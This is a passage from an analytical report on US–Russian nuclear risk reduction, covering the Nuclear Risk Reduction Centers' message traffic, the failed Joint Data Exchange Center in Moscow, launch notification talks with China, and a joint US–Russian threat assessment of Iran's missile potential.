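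Agreeing on the message formats took a lot of work. American and Soviet officials met in Washington, Moscow and Vienna in the spring of 1988 to prepare for a single treaty, and settled on more than three dozen formats for it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*.

### What the link carried

That treaty was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed less than three months after the agreement on the centers. It required each side to announce when its inspectors would arrive and when it was moving missiles to destruction sites. According to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012), the two centers exchanged 1,800 treaty messages by the end of 1988, almost all of them about the INF Treaty. The American center had a staff of 17. The Soviet center, under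 General Vladimir Medvedev, also ran the inspections.

By its tenth anniversary, the US center had sent and received 15,000 notifications under nearly 20 agreements. The New START treaty of 2010, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, eventually led to more than 25,000 notifications.

The centers soon expanded beyond the nuclear matters to which Soviet delegates had restricted them. In November 1991 the US center joined the communications network of what is now the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), which carries notices about conventional forces and exercises. It began handling chemical weapons notices in 1997. The United States and Russia began exchanging cyber notifications in 2013, and the United States later used a similar OSCE arrangement to report on the SolarWinds hack of 2020. In 2021 the US center became the National and Nuclear Risk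 Reduction Center. The Russian center also took on conventional matters, including notices under Russia's border agreements with China and three Central Asian states.

An appendix to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's paper lists the US center's traffic, using figures from the center's director. The table groups the larger entries for the appendix's first and last years. The figures cover all countries, so only part of the incoming traffic is Russian.

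| Subject | Received, 2017 | Sent, 2017 | Received, 2022 | Sent, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 1,035 | 1,172 | 891 | 1,182 |
| Conventional forces and exercises in Europe | 2,744 | 90 | 2,405 | 91 |
| Open Skies observation flights | 921 | 80 | none | none |
| Chemical weapons | 56 | 76 | 77 | 122 |
| Missile and space launches under the Hague Code of Conduct | 0 | 46 | 66 | 114 |

By 2022 about half of the messages concerned conventional forces in Europe, and roughly two-fifths concerned New START. But Hammer reports that the more than 1,000 messages a year Moscow was sending over its direct line to Washington were overwhelmingly under New START, so most of what Washington learned through that line depended on a single treaty.

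### Did the risk of war fall?

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centers have been effective in minimizing the risk of miscalculation. Their favorable verdict is unsurprising, since Gottemoeller was the chief US negotiator of New START, which relied on the centers every day. But they acknowledge that message counts do not show that risk has fallen, and that "there is little public evidence to determine causation" between the centers' work and the absence of accidental escalation. Their argument depends mainly on two episodes.

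On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels. The Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down because of the attack on the building, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the risk reduction center to tell Moscow about the alert and its cause, and to say that it was "not directed at Russia". The 1987 agreement allows such messages as a display of "good will", although no treaty requires them.

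The message was sensible, and without a separate line Armitage would have had to find another way to send it. It probably spared some Russian officers a few anxious hours, but there is no evidence that it averted a crisis. A government preparing an attack could have sent the same words, but these were believable because the whole world could see the emergency they referred to. Vladimir Putin was also the first foreign leader to call President Bush that day, and he offered help, so the Kremlin does not seem to have been close to misreading the alert.

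The other episode is the Russian alarm over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. Norway sent its notice of the launch to the Russian Foreign Ministry, not through the centers, and it never reached the Ministry of Defense. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a procedure involving the Russian NRRC would have delivered the notice to the right people and prevented the alarm.

This is plausible, since passing on launch notices was the center's daily job and it was already inside the right ministry. But nobody knows why the original notice went astray, so it could also have gone astray between the center and the radar crew. The existing 1988 agreement would not have helped, because it covers strategic missiles, not research rockets, and Norway is not a party to it. And if Podvig is right about the alarm, the danger was smaller than the paper assumes.

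A third episode, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov mention for another purpose, seems to me at least as informative. When Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a "special duty regime" at the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States postponed a test of an intercontinental missile, even though it had a working line to Moscow and an agreed format for announcing such launches. Washington evidently did not want to rely on a notice alone while Russian forces were on special alert.

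Better data would settle only part of the question. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how fast the centers translate routine messages and pass them to other agencies, but add that the effect on risk would still depend on who reads the messages and how they react. The record does indicate that the centers deliver messages reliably and cost very little, since they need only a handful of people on duty and some communications equipment. At that price, they would be worth keeping even if they prevented only one bad misunderstanding in several decades.

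### What survived the end of New START

Russia kept sending New START notifications after it invaded Ukraine. It sent 891 in 2022, up from 677 in 2021 and 825 in 2020. It stopped after Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, and Moscow said it would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine. The United States continued sending its own notifications until June, hoping to draw Russia back.

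The line stayed open, and operators on both sides kept testing it. Hammer found that by December 2023 the only substantive messages Russia still sent were occasional launch notices. American officials expected the year's total from Russia to be less than 10% of the 2019 figure. Gottemoeller told Hammer that the United States had never relied on notifications alone to follow Russia's forces, but that "we have lost something there".

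New START expired in February 2026, so Russia has no treaty to return to. Launch notification survived because it falls under a separate 1988 agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, reports that Russian officials have reiterated their commitment to launch notification and nuclear crisis communication.

*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that modest, clearly defined agreements of this kind have proved "durable and successful". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' summary of the work presents the 1988 agreement as a model of how technical cooperation can survive extreme political tension.

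It is easier to defend the claim that the centers have been durable than the claim that they have been successful. The launch notifications, which have lasted, also required the least of the two governments. They reveal little, because the other side's satellites and radars would probably detect the missile anyway. The New START notifications, which did not last, revealed much more, including movements of heavy bombers and the production of new weapons.

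The survival of such an agreement may mean little for the wider relationship, as India and Pakistan show. The Congressional Research Service reports that they still maintain their agreement on announcing missile tests. It also cites the US intelligence community's 2026 judgment that their relations "remain a risk for nuclear conflict", and notes that Washington helped them reduce the risk as recently as spring 2025. Announcing a missile test can keep it from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't address the disputes that might lead to a real attack.

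On 5 February 2026 the US military command in Europe announced that the United States and Russia would re-establish a high-level military dialogue, but did not explain what that meant. The Moscow Times' *The U.S. and Russian Militaries Are Talking Again*, an opinion piece by a veteran of many such exchanges, predicts that the dialogue will help less than people hope but will be better than not talking.

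The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8086* (2026), introduced on 25 March and backed by Representatives Keating and Baumgartner, would write the American center into law and require it to operate 24 hours a day. The center would always need at least one linguist on duty who can translate both Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The Mandarin requirement would prepare it for regular communication with Beijing, which currently has no launch notification agreement with Washington.

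### China and the search for a wider arrangement

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine fired a long-range missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2026) that Beijing had given the United States only a few hours' notice and too little detail. The Arms Control Association's *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* reports that New Zealand's foreign minister also complained of receiving only hours of warning. The Chinese navy said in a statement reported by Janes that it had notified "relevant countries" in advance and followed international law and practice.

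The two accounts do not really conflict, because China did give notice and no agreement with Washington required it to give more. The closest thing to a general standard is the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement under which 145 countries have agreed to announce missile and space launches. China has not joined. Even the United States did not send its first notice under the code until May 2010, more than seven years after it took effect.

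China had also notified the United States before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. *The Pilot*, a policy digest from the Hawaii research institute Pacific Forum, describes that notice as a potentially positive shift, but the July test makes this view harder to defend. Neither notice followed the Hague procedures, according to *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

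On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries called on all relevant countries to join a more regular arrangement for announcing launches, in the *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), available from Finland's Foreign Ministry. A copy from Latvia's Foreign Ministry lists the terms as at least 24 hours' notice, with the general class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. Washington and Moscow have followed much the same standard since 1988.

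Beijing says that a formal agreement with Washington could compromise its operational security and help American intelligence. Yet China already has a launch notification agreement with Russia, so it must object more to notifying the United States than to notification itself. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suspect that the Chinese government is also reluctant because it is not used to sending routine messages without constant supervision from above. They propose starting with briefings among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). The five could then adopt common launch notices and later build a shared network of centers. They think this network could also host the talks on doctrine that Nunn and Warner wanted in 1983.

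Washington has since proposed part of this. In May 2026 the State Department disclosed that it had proposed launch notification and a nuclear crisis communication arrangement among the five, but acknowledged that these "have not yet gained consensus". Britain and France joined the United States that month in calling for a launch notification mechanism, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

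The larger powers disagree about who should take part in nuclear talks. Russia wants any talks to include Britain and France. The US secretary of state insisted in July that true arms control must include China, and China has long replied that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) calls the three-way meeting unprecedented. It also notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts in their arsenals.

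That omission may matter more than what the statement says, which sets out no steps for managing nuclear risks and does not commit China to announcing its next missile test. The previous formal US–Chinese meeting on nuclear arms control took place in November 2023. China declined to hold another, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

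## Why was the Joint Data Exchange Center agreed but never opened?

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers pass on what each government chooses to announce about its own activities. The Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) would have gone further by letting American and Russian officers work together in Moscow and see what both countries' satellites and radars were detecting. American and Russian presidents endorsed the idea in 1998, 2000, 2002 and 2009, but the center never opened.

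### From a summit promise to a signed agreement

Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin signed a joint statement on sharing early-warning data in Moscow on 2 September 1998. Robert Bell, a Clinton adviser, had described the terms the day before in a White House briefing (*Press Briefing by Robert Bell*, 1998). The two countries would exchange data continuously and almost in real time. The data would come from satellites and radars and cover ballistic missiles and space rockets launched anywhere in the world. Each government would process its own data before sharing it. Any country could join a separate scheme for announcing launches in advance. A jointly staffed center was only a possibility for experts to consider.

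Bell gave two reasons for the agreement. The first was to prevent a nuclear launch based on misread data. Bell mentioned the 1995 alarm over a Norwegian research rocket and the decay of Russia's warning system, which had lost another radar the previous day, at Skrunda in Latvia. But Ted Warner, the Pentagon official at the briefing, thought the danger of an accidental Russian launch was already very low. The second reason was the worldwide spread of ballistic missiles. North Korea had just fired a Taepo Dong-1 rocket, and Bell said this was the kind of launch the Americans would have reported to Moscow.

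The two governments had prepared very little. In *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*, Steinbruner, a University of Maryland scholar who directed an American Academy of Arts and Sciences study on the subject, describes cursory negotiations between Clinton, who was caught up in impeachment, and Yeltsin, whose health was failing. He writes that the security bureaucracies treated the promise as a symbolic exercise that would not change how they ran their warning systems. The talks stopped in the spring of 1999, when Russia objected sharply to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo.

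The officers came back together because people worried that warning systems might fail when 1999 became 2000, since many older programs stored years as two digits. From 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, eighteen Russian officers worked with American counterparts at a temporary center at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, near but separate from the main American warning center inside Cheyenne Mountain.

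The Pentagon had first planned the Colorado facility as a place to train its own staff for the shared warning project. An official in the U.S. Department of Defense's background briefing *US-Russia Shared Early Warning Agreement* (2000) credited "a bright guy" with the idea of using the facility for the Year 2000 problem, and recalled that "there wasn't much going on, which was good". A NORAD spokesman, quoted in Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center*, called it a building block for a permanent center. The visit showed that the officers could work together and that the equipment ran, but nothing alarming happened, so it did not show how the officers would behave during an alarm.

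By the spring of 2000, Vladimir Putin was president and Russian anger over Kosovo was fading, but a new dispute over missile defense had begun. In July 1999 Clinton had signed a law committing the United States to deploy a national missile defense as soon as the technology allowed. Deployment required changes to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Russia regarded as the foundation of its security agreements with Washington. Steinbruner thinks the two presidents returned to shared early warning apparently to get around this impasse.

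The United States and Russia signed a memorandum establishing the center on 4 June 2000. Clinton (2000), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, called it "the first permanent U.S.-Russia military operation ever", although the agreement ran for ten years and could be extended five years at a time. In July the two countries promised, in a joint statement published by the White House, to have the center working within the year.

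In December, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Russian Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov signed a second memorandum, under which the two countries would notify each other before and after missile and space launches. Some American critics feared that it would hinder US access to space. According to the Congressional Research Service, the military space community reportedly approved it because governments could skip a notice for national security reasons. The notices would have gone into a database at the center, so this agreement stalled along with the first.

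### What the center would have done

The June agreement, published in full in the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), divides the exchange into three phases. In the first, each side would report any launch it detected of either country's intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles and, "with rare exceptions", space rockets. The second would add both countries' other ballistic missiles that could fly more than 1,500 kilometers or climb above 500 kilometers.

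The center would cover other countries' launches only in its third phase, and only some of them. Each side would report a missile that could fly farther or higher than 500 kilometers if it was due to cross or land on American or Russian territory. A similar rule would apply to space rockets. Each side would also report any launch by another country that it believed the other side's warning system might misinterpret.

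This was much narrower than the worldwide coverage of 1998. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning System Agreement*, a reporter asked whether the Americans would have to mention an Israeli launch that was not heading for Russia, and an official confirmed that they would not. The memorandum did require both governments to consider worldwide coverage later.

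A report would contain seven items. The right-hand column of the table gives rough calculations of what each level of precision would leave open.

| Item in the report | Precision | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Launch time | One minute | Little that matters for identifying the launch |
| Launch location | One minute of latitude and longitude | The position within about 2 km |
| Missile type | A broad class, such as intercontinental or medium-range | The model and the number of warheads |
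| Direction of launch | One degree | A band about 100 km wide at intercontinental range |
| Impact area | For a joint commission to define later | Unknown until the commission defines it |
| Impact time, if known | One minute | About 400 km of flight for an intercontinental warhead |
| Number of missiles | "Single" or "multiple" | Whether "multiple" means 2 or 200 |

To see how the center would have worked, suppose it has reached its third phase and a Middle Eastern country tests a missile with a range of 2,000 kilometers. The missile takes off at 09:14 and heads north on a course that will cross southern Russia.

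An American satellite detects the heat of the rocket motor. Ground stations in the United States process the signal and work out the direction of flight. Because the path crosses Russian territory, the Americans have to report it. Within a minute, a map on the American screen in Moscow shows the launch point and direction, with the time, the coordinates, the class "medium-range", an estimated impact at 09:27 and the word "single". The report does not identify which sensor detected the launch.

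A separate Russian screen beside it shows what Russia's sensors have found, which may be nothing if its satellites are not covering the area. The designers decided not to merge the data, so the officers have to compare the two screens by eye. If the Russian radar later picks up an object that doesn't quite match, a Russian officer can ask the American at the next desk, who has a secure line to headquarters. The officials at the June briefing expected the crews to be mostly lieutenants and captains, with access to duty colonels and generals on both sides. They said this personal contact was the main reason to build a center instead of just connecting two computers.

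In this example, Russian commanders would learn that the missile came from a third country, even if their own satellites had missed the launch. The center could not stop a real attack. But as the Pentagon official said of a possible North Korean strike on the United States, shared data would at least show who had fired.

The Americans would have to report a missile flying west, away from both countries, only if they thought Russia might misread it. The negotiators wrote this rule with the Norwegian rocket in mind. But a reporter at the briefing pointed out that Western governments had found that launch completely unambiguous in 1995, so they might not have thought it worth reporting. The official replied that rocket launches near Russia's borders would generally qualify. That would probably cover a repeat of the Norwegian case, but the rule still depended on one side predicting what would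 frighten the other.

The site was an old schoolhouse at 16 Tayninskaya Street, about 40 minutes from central Moscow. Two Americans and two Russians, drawn from six crews, would be on duty at all hours. The staff list had 16 Americans and 81 Russians, 50 of them security personnel. The Pentagon estimated that buying and renovating the property would cost about $7 million, which the two governments would split, and expected to spend another $700,000 on American equipment. It hoped to have the building ready in a year, train for three months, and complete all three phases within a year of opening. The memorandum set no dates for the phases, and both governments had to agree before moving to each new one.

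### Steinbruner's critique

Steinbruner thought the center might do harm as well as good. Nuclear deterrence is safe only if each country trusts the other not to launch because of a false alarm. The United States could offer that assurance because it had two reliable ways of detecting an attack, but Russia could not because it did not have even one type of sensor continuously covering the routes an attack might take. The project's implicit purpose was to strengthen Russian warning, and Steinbruner found the memorandum inadequate for that purpose.

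In Steinbruner's view, the best possible arrangement would share all sensor data in real time. Both sides would interpret the data with the same software at the same time, and both would be sure that nobody could corrupt the system or suddenly switch it off. The JDEC would have had restrictions, filters and delays, each of which leaves more room for suspicion.

The reports would also have included no measure of statistical uncertainty. For example, the American screen might show a direction of 10 degrees while a Russian radar showed 14. If the officers knew that both sensors were usually accurate to within five degrees, they could ignore the gap. Without that knowledge, a Russian officer couldn't tell an ordinary measurement error from an American attempt to mislead. The reports would also have omitted an attack's exact size and targets, which commanders would most need to know.

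Steinbruner accepted that such a center would probably help a little in calm times, when it would be easy to confirm that nobody was attacking, but he worried more about a confrontation. Russian nuclear forces were vulnerable to a surprise attack, even by conventional aircraft, so Russia relied on being able to retaliate quickly. If American aircraft were operating near Russia in a crisis like the one over Kosovo, Russian officers would need far more from the center than it could provide. A center that had seemed successful until then would be "a potential catastrophe waiting to happen". He added that nobody would license a nuclear reactor with such an obvious way of failing.

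Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected that Moscow would not rely on information from the United States in times of tension, according to a 2001 news report that Fox News (2015) republished. A suspected attacker could fake the data it shares. Forden proposed helping Russia repair its own warning system.

The two objections partly conflict. If Russian officers ignored American data in a crisis, as Forden expected, the data could not mislead them, and the center would be useless but fairly harmless. The danger Steinbruner feared arises only if officers have come to depend on the data. Both objections could hold, however, if an ordinary technical fault cut off the American feed during a confrontation, because officers who had never trusted the data might still take its absence as a sign of attack.

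American officials defended the limits. The center was meant to prevent false warnings, and the official at the June briefing thought filtering out irrelevant launches would not hinder this. Steinbruner conceded that Russia would get essentially the same information the United States had long given its allies, and that this was remarkable by historical standards.

The defenders also argued that limited sharing could grow, because officers would learn to trust each other while reporting simple launches, and their governments would then allow them to exchange more. Some Russian experts doubted that the first step would be useful enough to lead to a second. They preferred to share everything about one region of common concern, such as Iran, and then extend the area or invite more countries. But American satellites work the same way everywhere, so detailed data about Iranian launches would have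 shown Russia how well the United States could see Russian ones. The trade-off between transparency and security therefore arose earlier in the Russian plan than in the American one.

Nobody can say whether the center would have grown, since it never reached its first phase. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers did expand after a modest start, which supports the defenders' view, but Russia later stopped sending the most revealing messages those centers carried.

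Steinbruner's own remedy was much bolder. The two countries would share sensor output, radar signals and the software for interpreting them, giving up the ability to surprise each other with a missile attack. Steinbruner admitted that the United States would lose more than Russia but thought the exchange well worthwhile. He also doubted that either bureaucracy would propose it. That doubt seems justified, since the two governments failed to renovate the schoolhouse meant to house the center.

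### Taxes and liability

When President George W. Bush first met Putin in June 2001, the building stood abandoned on an overgrown lot. Local teenagers were reportedly using it as a place to drink. (The Clinton Library nevertheless describes the center as "staffed 24 hours a day" in its guide to the records.)

Officials usually blamed two legal questions: whether the United States would pay Russian taxes and customs duties on the equipment it brought in, and who would pay if something went wrong, especially during construction. The negotiators had left both unanswered in June 2000 so that the presidents could sign the memorandum. On taxes, it says only that the two sides will agree later. On liability, it bars any construction, apart from design work, until agreements are in force, so failure to settle that question could block the whole project.

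Philip Jamison, the Pentagon official responsible for the project, told a Washington seminar in 2001 that the delay "essentially boils down to diplomatic issues". Russia insisted that the United States pay taxes on its equipment and accept liability for the construction. American officials did not want to set a precedent that might cause trouble elsewhere. Jamison thought testing could start at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled these matters within two months, but they did not. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* reports that Admiral James Ellis named cost-sharing and liability among several unresolved issues. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress withheld half of the center's money until Russia agreed on cost-sharing, taxes and liability, and that progress stopped in 2002.

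Other programs suggest that the legal disputes over the center, including the one over customs duties, were not a pretext, at least on the American side. In late 2003 a dispute over liability also ended US funding for a Russian plant that would turn weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, and closed a program to create civilian jobs in Russia's secret nuclear cities. The Bush administration had been trying to shrink the jobs program anyway, but the plutonium plant was part of its own revised plan, so it was apparently willing to lose a project it wanted rather than give up legal protection for US companies.

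The best evidence about the Russian side comes from a leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). By then the two countries had settled the plutonium dispute with a 2006 protocol, and the Americans proposed to reuse its language. The chief Russian negotiator, Alexander Bavykin, saw no need for it, because the center would contain no nuclear material. When he asked what damage the Americans had in mind, they suggested a drunken visitor wrecking the computers, an accident in the parking lot, or a design fault that made a terrorist attack worse for the neighbors.

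After some resistance, the Russians provisionally agreed that the two governments would not sue each other, and accepted a more limited protection for American officials. The two sides still disagreed about American contractors. Bavykin wanted them to buy insurance and answer to Russian law like anyone else, and said the ministry could not tell the Russian parliament that firms would be immune. But both sides agreed that Russian subcontractors would fall under Russian law, and the Americans expected to have one American prime contractor, with Russians as most of the workers. So after eight years, the liability dispute was largely about how Russian law would treat one American company.

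Taxes looked even easier to settle, although the Russian Finance Ministry had not yet given its view. According to another leaked cable, the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-Russia JDEC Experts Meetings (Site Security and Legal Issues)* (2008), the Americans proposed meeting in Moscow to discuss the building's security on 5 August and taxes on the 6th or on the 7th, the day Russia and Georgia went to war.

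### Other explanations for the failure

Cost does little to explain why the center never opened. It would have taken a tiny share of either country's defense budget, even though Russia was struggling to pay for its nuclear forces. The two sides argued about who would pay, and in 2008 an American lawyer worried that taxing contractors would leave the United States with more than half the bill. But that dispute was about fairness and precedent, over a sum either government could have afforded.

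The change of administration in Washington did more damage. Steinbruner thinks Bush's inauguration in January 2001 "effectively suspended" the project, because the new administration was more interested in missile defense and suspicious of anything Clinton had done. The timing supports this, since the center was still waiting for the new administration's policy review when it should have been nearly ready to open. But Bush and Putin declared in May 2002 that they remained committed to it, and the Bush administration was still negotiating in 2008. The project lost a year or so because of the handover, and perhaps also the momentum from the Colorado center.

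Missile defense is the strongest political explanation, but mainly for the later years. Collina (2010), in *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification*, wrote that tax and liability issues delayed the center first, and Russian concerns about Bush's missile-defense plans came later. The timing fits this account, since Putin signed the 2000 memorandum during the ABM dispute and reaffirmed it in 2002, a few months after Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty.

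Sharing warning data became more closely tied to missile defense in 2007, when Washington began negotiating to put interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. According to a chronology in the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), the Americans offered that October to share near-real-time warning data in Moscow, near Brussels or both, and presented this as one of several measures to ease Russian fears about the new sites. An arrangement designed to prevent false alarms had become part of a bargain over missile defense sites that Russia opposed.

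Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, rejected that order of business in December 2008. *Security Dialogue Discussions, Moscow, Russia, December 15, 2008* (2009), another leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy in Moscow, records that he wanted to start over with a joint discussion of the threat, followed by a jointly designed missile defense and joint data centers. Six months earlier, the center had needed only a tax agreement and a contractor clause. Under his proposal, it would have to wait until Moscow and Washington agreed about Iran.

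Low priority is harder to document, because governments rarely admit to it, but there are signs of it. In June 2007, seven years after the signing, the Americans invited Russia to new talks, and a Russian diplomat replied that Moscow had still not worked out its position, according to the U.S. Embassy Moscow's *JDEC Invitation Delivered to Russian Foreign Ministry* (2007). The American delegations proposed for August 2008 included nobody above the rank of colonel or its civilian equivalent. Officials who believed that the danger of an accidental launch was already very low also had little reason to argue with their own lawyers.

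The center's cautious design may have made this worse. Russia would have received data too coarse for the decisions that mattered most, and the United States would have received data from a weaker warning system than its own, so neither government would have lost much by waiting another year.

The legal disputes were therefore real causes of the delay, and under the memorandum they could stop construction. But they were not very difficult to resolve. In one day in 2008, experts removed most of the liability problem by using language their governments had already accepted elsewhere. Presidents who badly wanted the center could have ordered the same work in 2001. After August 2008, the legal questions no longer determined whether the center would open, and Russia's later conditions suggest that resolving them would not have been enough. However, the cables are American accounts, and Russian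 records might show that missile defense influenced Moscow's tax and liability lawyers before then.

### Later attempts

Some American officials hoped to improve Russia's early warning more directly. Under a project called RAMOS, for Russian-American Observation Satellite, the two countries would have built and operated a pair of satellites. The satellites would have observed the same rocket in infrared from widely separated angles, much as two eyes judge distance. As soon as a missile's motor stopped burning, they could have calculated its path precisely and predicted where its warheads would land. They could also have observed weather and the environment.

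RAMOS had an advantage over the data center, since neither country would have had to take the other's word for what a jointly run satellite detected. Steinbruner wanted the two projects to reinforce each other, but neither government connected them. The Pentagon official at the 2000 briefing described RAMOS as a roughly $100 million program that might lead to Russia's next generation of warning satellites but would not fill the existing gaps soon. The United States dropped the project in 2004 without launching either satellite. Its cost and slow returns probably counted against it, though it is unclear how much.

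The two countries returned to the data center in July 2009, when Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev announced in *Joint Statement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* that experts were "intensifying dialogue" on establishing it. In September the United States announced that it was canceling its planned missile-defense sites in Poland and the Czech Republic in favor of a different system. Russia had postponed its decision on the data center until after that announcement, according to the U.S. Embassy Moscow's *ASD/ISA Vershbow's September 30 Visit to Moscow* (2009).

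Alexander Vershbow, the visiting US assistant secretary of defense, suggested opening the center first and linking radars later, as defenders of gradual growth had proposed in 2000. The Russians agreed that the two countries should link their warning systems but were more interested in joint technology projects than in exchanging information. They also worried that the new system would eventually be able to intercept intercontinental missiles.

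The memorandum's ten-year term ended on 4 June 2010. Twenty days later, Obama and Medvedev issued a statement about efforts "to establish a mechanism" for exchanging launch data, roughly the stage Clinton and Yeltsin had reached in 1998. Ten years earlier, Collina noted, the Americans had wanted to support Russia's weak warning system, but now both governments saw the exchange as a way to cooperate on missile defense. The revival never produced a center of its own, and the idea passed into talks between Russia and NATO.

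In those talks, Medvedev proposed in November 2010 that Russia and NATO run a common missile defense for Europe, with each responsible for its own sector. The Americans wanted something smaller, and in the spring of 2011 they proposed data centers and a study of how NATO and Russia might combine sensor data. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Woolsey Misinformed on Missile Defense Cooperation with Russia* (2011) describes a planned Joint Data Fusion Center that would have given NATO officers warning data from Russian radars near Iran. In this respect the exchange would have been more even than the JDEC's, because Russia had something that NATO lacked.

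But Russia also wanted limits on American missile defenses, and Obama had promised not to accept any. According to the Washington Times (2011), the State Department had prepared a draft cooperation agreement for signing at a summit in May, but Obama turned it down because of concern that it would impose such limits. That month, Medvedev said he was not satisfied with the American response to his own proposals and warned of an arms race after 2020.

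NATO tried again at its Chicago summit in May 2012, offering Russia two joint centers, one for combining data and one for planning operations. Officers from both sides had already explored a joint center in a computer-assisted exercise in Germany that March, so the practical work was further along than the political negotiations. According to Riki Ellison, a missile-defense advocate quoted in The Moscow Times' *Secret Data Offered for Missile Shield Approval*, what Russia most wanted in return for cooperating was the speed of American interceptors when their motors burned out. Russia could have used the figure to check that the interceptors were too slow to catch its missiles, but Ellison pointed out that it could also have used the figure to design ways around them.

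Like the data center, the fusion center had come to depend on a missile-defense agreement, and neither side would accept the other's terms for one. The 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches had no such condition, and it is still in force. In October 2013 Putin dissolved the Russian government's working group on missile-defense cooperation with NATO. American and Russian officials exchanged proposals one last time in New York that December. On 7 March 2014 the Pentagon suspended all contacts with the Russian military over Russia's seizure of Crimea.

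## Do rivals believe each other's threat assessments and warnings?

In December 2008, Russia's deputy foreign minister called for a joint discussion of the missile threat. A group of American and Russian scientists had already been discussing it together for nine months. The EastWest Institute, a research organization in New York, had asked them to work out what Iran could build.

### A joint report on Iran

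The project began in 2007, when sixteen senior Americans and Russians met privately in Moscow. James Jones, a retired Marine general, was among the Americans, and Anatoly Safonov, a presidential representative, led the Russians. The United States said its planned missile-defense sites in Poland and the Czech Republic were protection against Iran, but Russia believed they were aimed at Russia. According to the EastWest Institute's *Iran's Nuclear and Missile Potential*, the participants could not easily agree on Iran's intentions, so they asked scientists to assess only what Iran was technically capable of and left motives and policy for later discussion.

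Six American and six Russian experts took part in the joint threat assessment on Iran. David Holloway, a Stanford historian of nuclear weapons, led the Americans, and Leonid Ryabikhin led the Russians. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment On Iran* (2009) lists Holloway's colleagues, including the physicist Richard Garwin, the former Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker and Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The two teams worked separately, met four times and used only open sources.

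Holloway expected the joint assessment to take three weeks to write, but it took five months. In an account published by the EastWest Institute, Holloway recalls that the Russians were reluctant to mention Russian technology transfers to Iran, while the Americans tended to think Iran was closer to a nuclear device than the Russians did. Everyone had to agree on every word, which produced "an enormous amount of email traffic".

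The report came out on 19 May 2009. It estimated that Iran could make a simple nuclear device in one to three years and would then need about five more to turn it into a warhead, according to Fox News (2015). This is the source of the headline figure of at least six years for a warhead that would fit on a missile. The EastWest Institute's *Iran missile threat not seen in six years* gives the other main estimate, six to eight years for a missile that could carry 1,000 kg over 2,000 km. Without outside help, Iran would need at least ten to fifteen years to master intercontinental missile technology. The experts concluded that going ahead with the sites in Poland and the Czech Republic made no sense.

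Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the US Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the report rested on "a lot of assumptions that are not accurate". Satellite Today's *New Report By Russian And U.S. Analysts Sees No Iranian Nuke-Tipped ICBM* (2009) pointed out that Postol and another of the Americans, Philip Coyle, were long-standing critics of missile defense. This complaint is fair, because the two governments were quarreling over missile defense and at least two of the six Americans already opposed their own government's position, which makes their agreement with the Russians less surprising.

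The Israeli missile engineer Rubin (2009) objected in particular to the experts' statement that there was no reliable information on Iran's solid-fuel rocket motors and "therefore no basis on which to make an assessment". Iran had flown a large two-stage solid-fuel missile, the Sejjil, six months earlier and released film of it. It flew another on 20 May, the day after the report appeared.

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, was the more surprising critic. In *Compromise in Threat Assessment* (2010), he praised the report as the first of its kind but thought the experts had compromised and somewhat underestimated the engines and ranges of Iran's missiles. They had also assumed a warhead of about 1,000 kg, although Iraqi designs found years earlier ranged from 415 to 868 kg. Dvorkin's complaint deserves more weight than O'Reilly's because a Russian officer had political reasons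 to welcome a low estimate.

### How the estimates have held up

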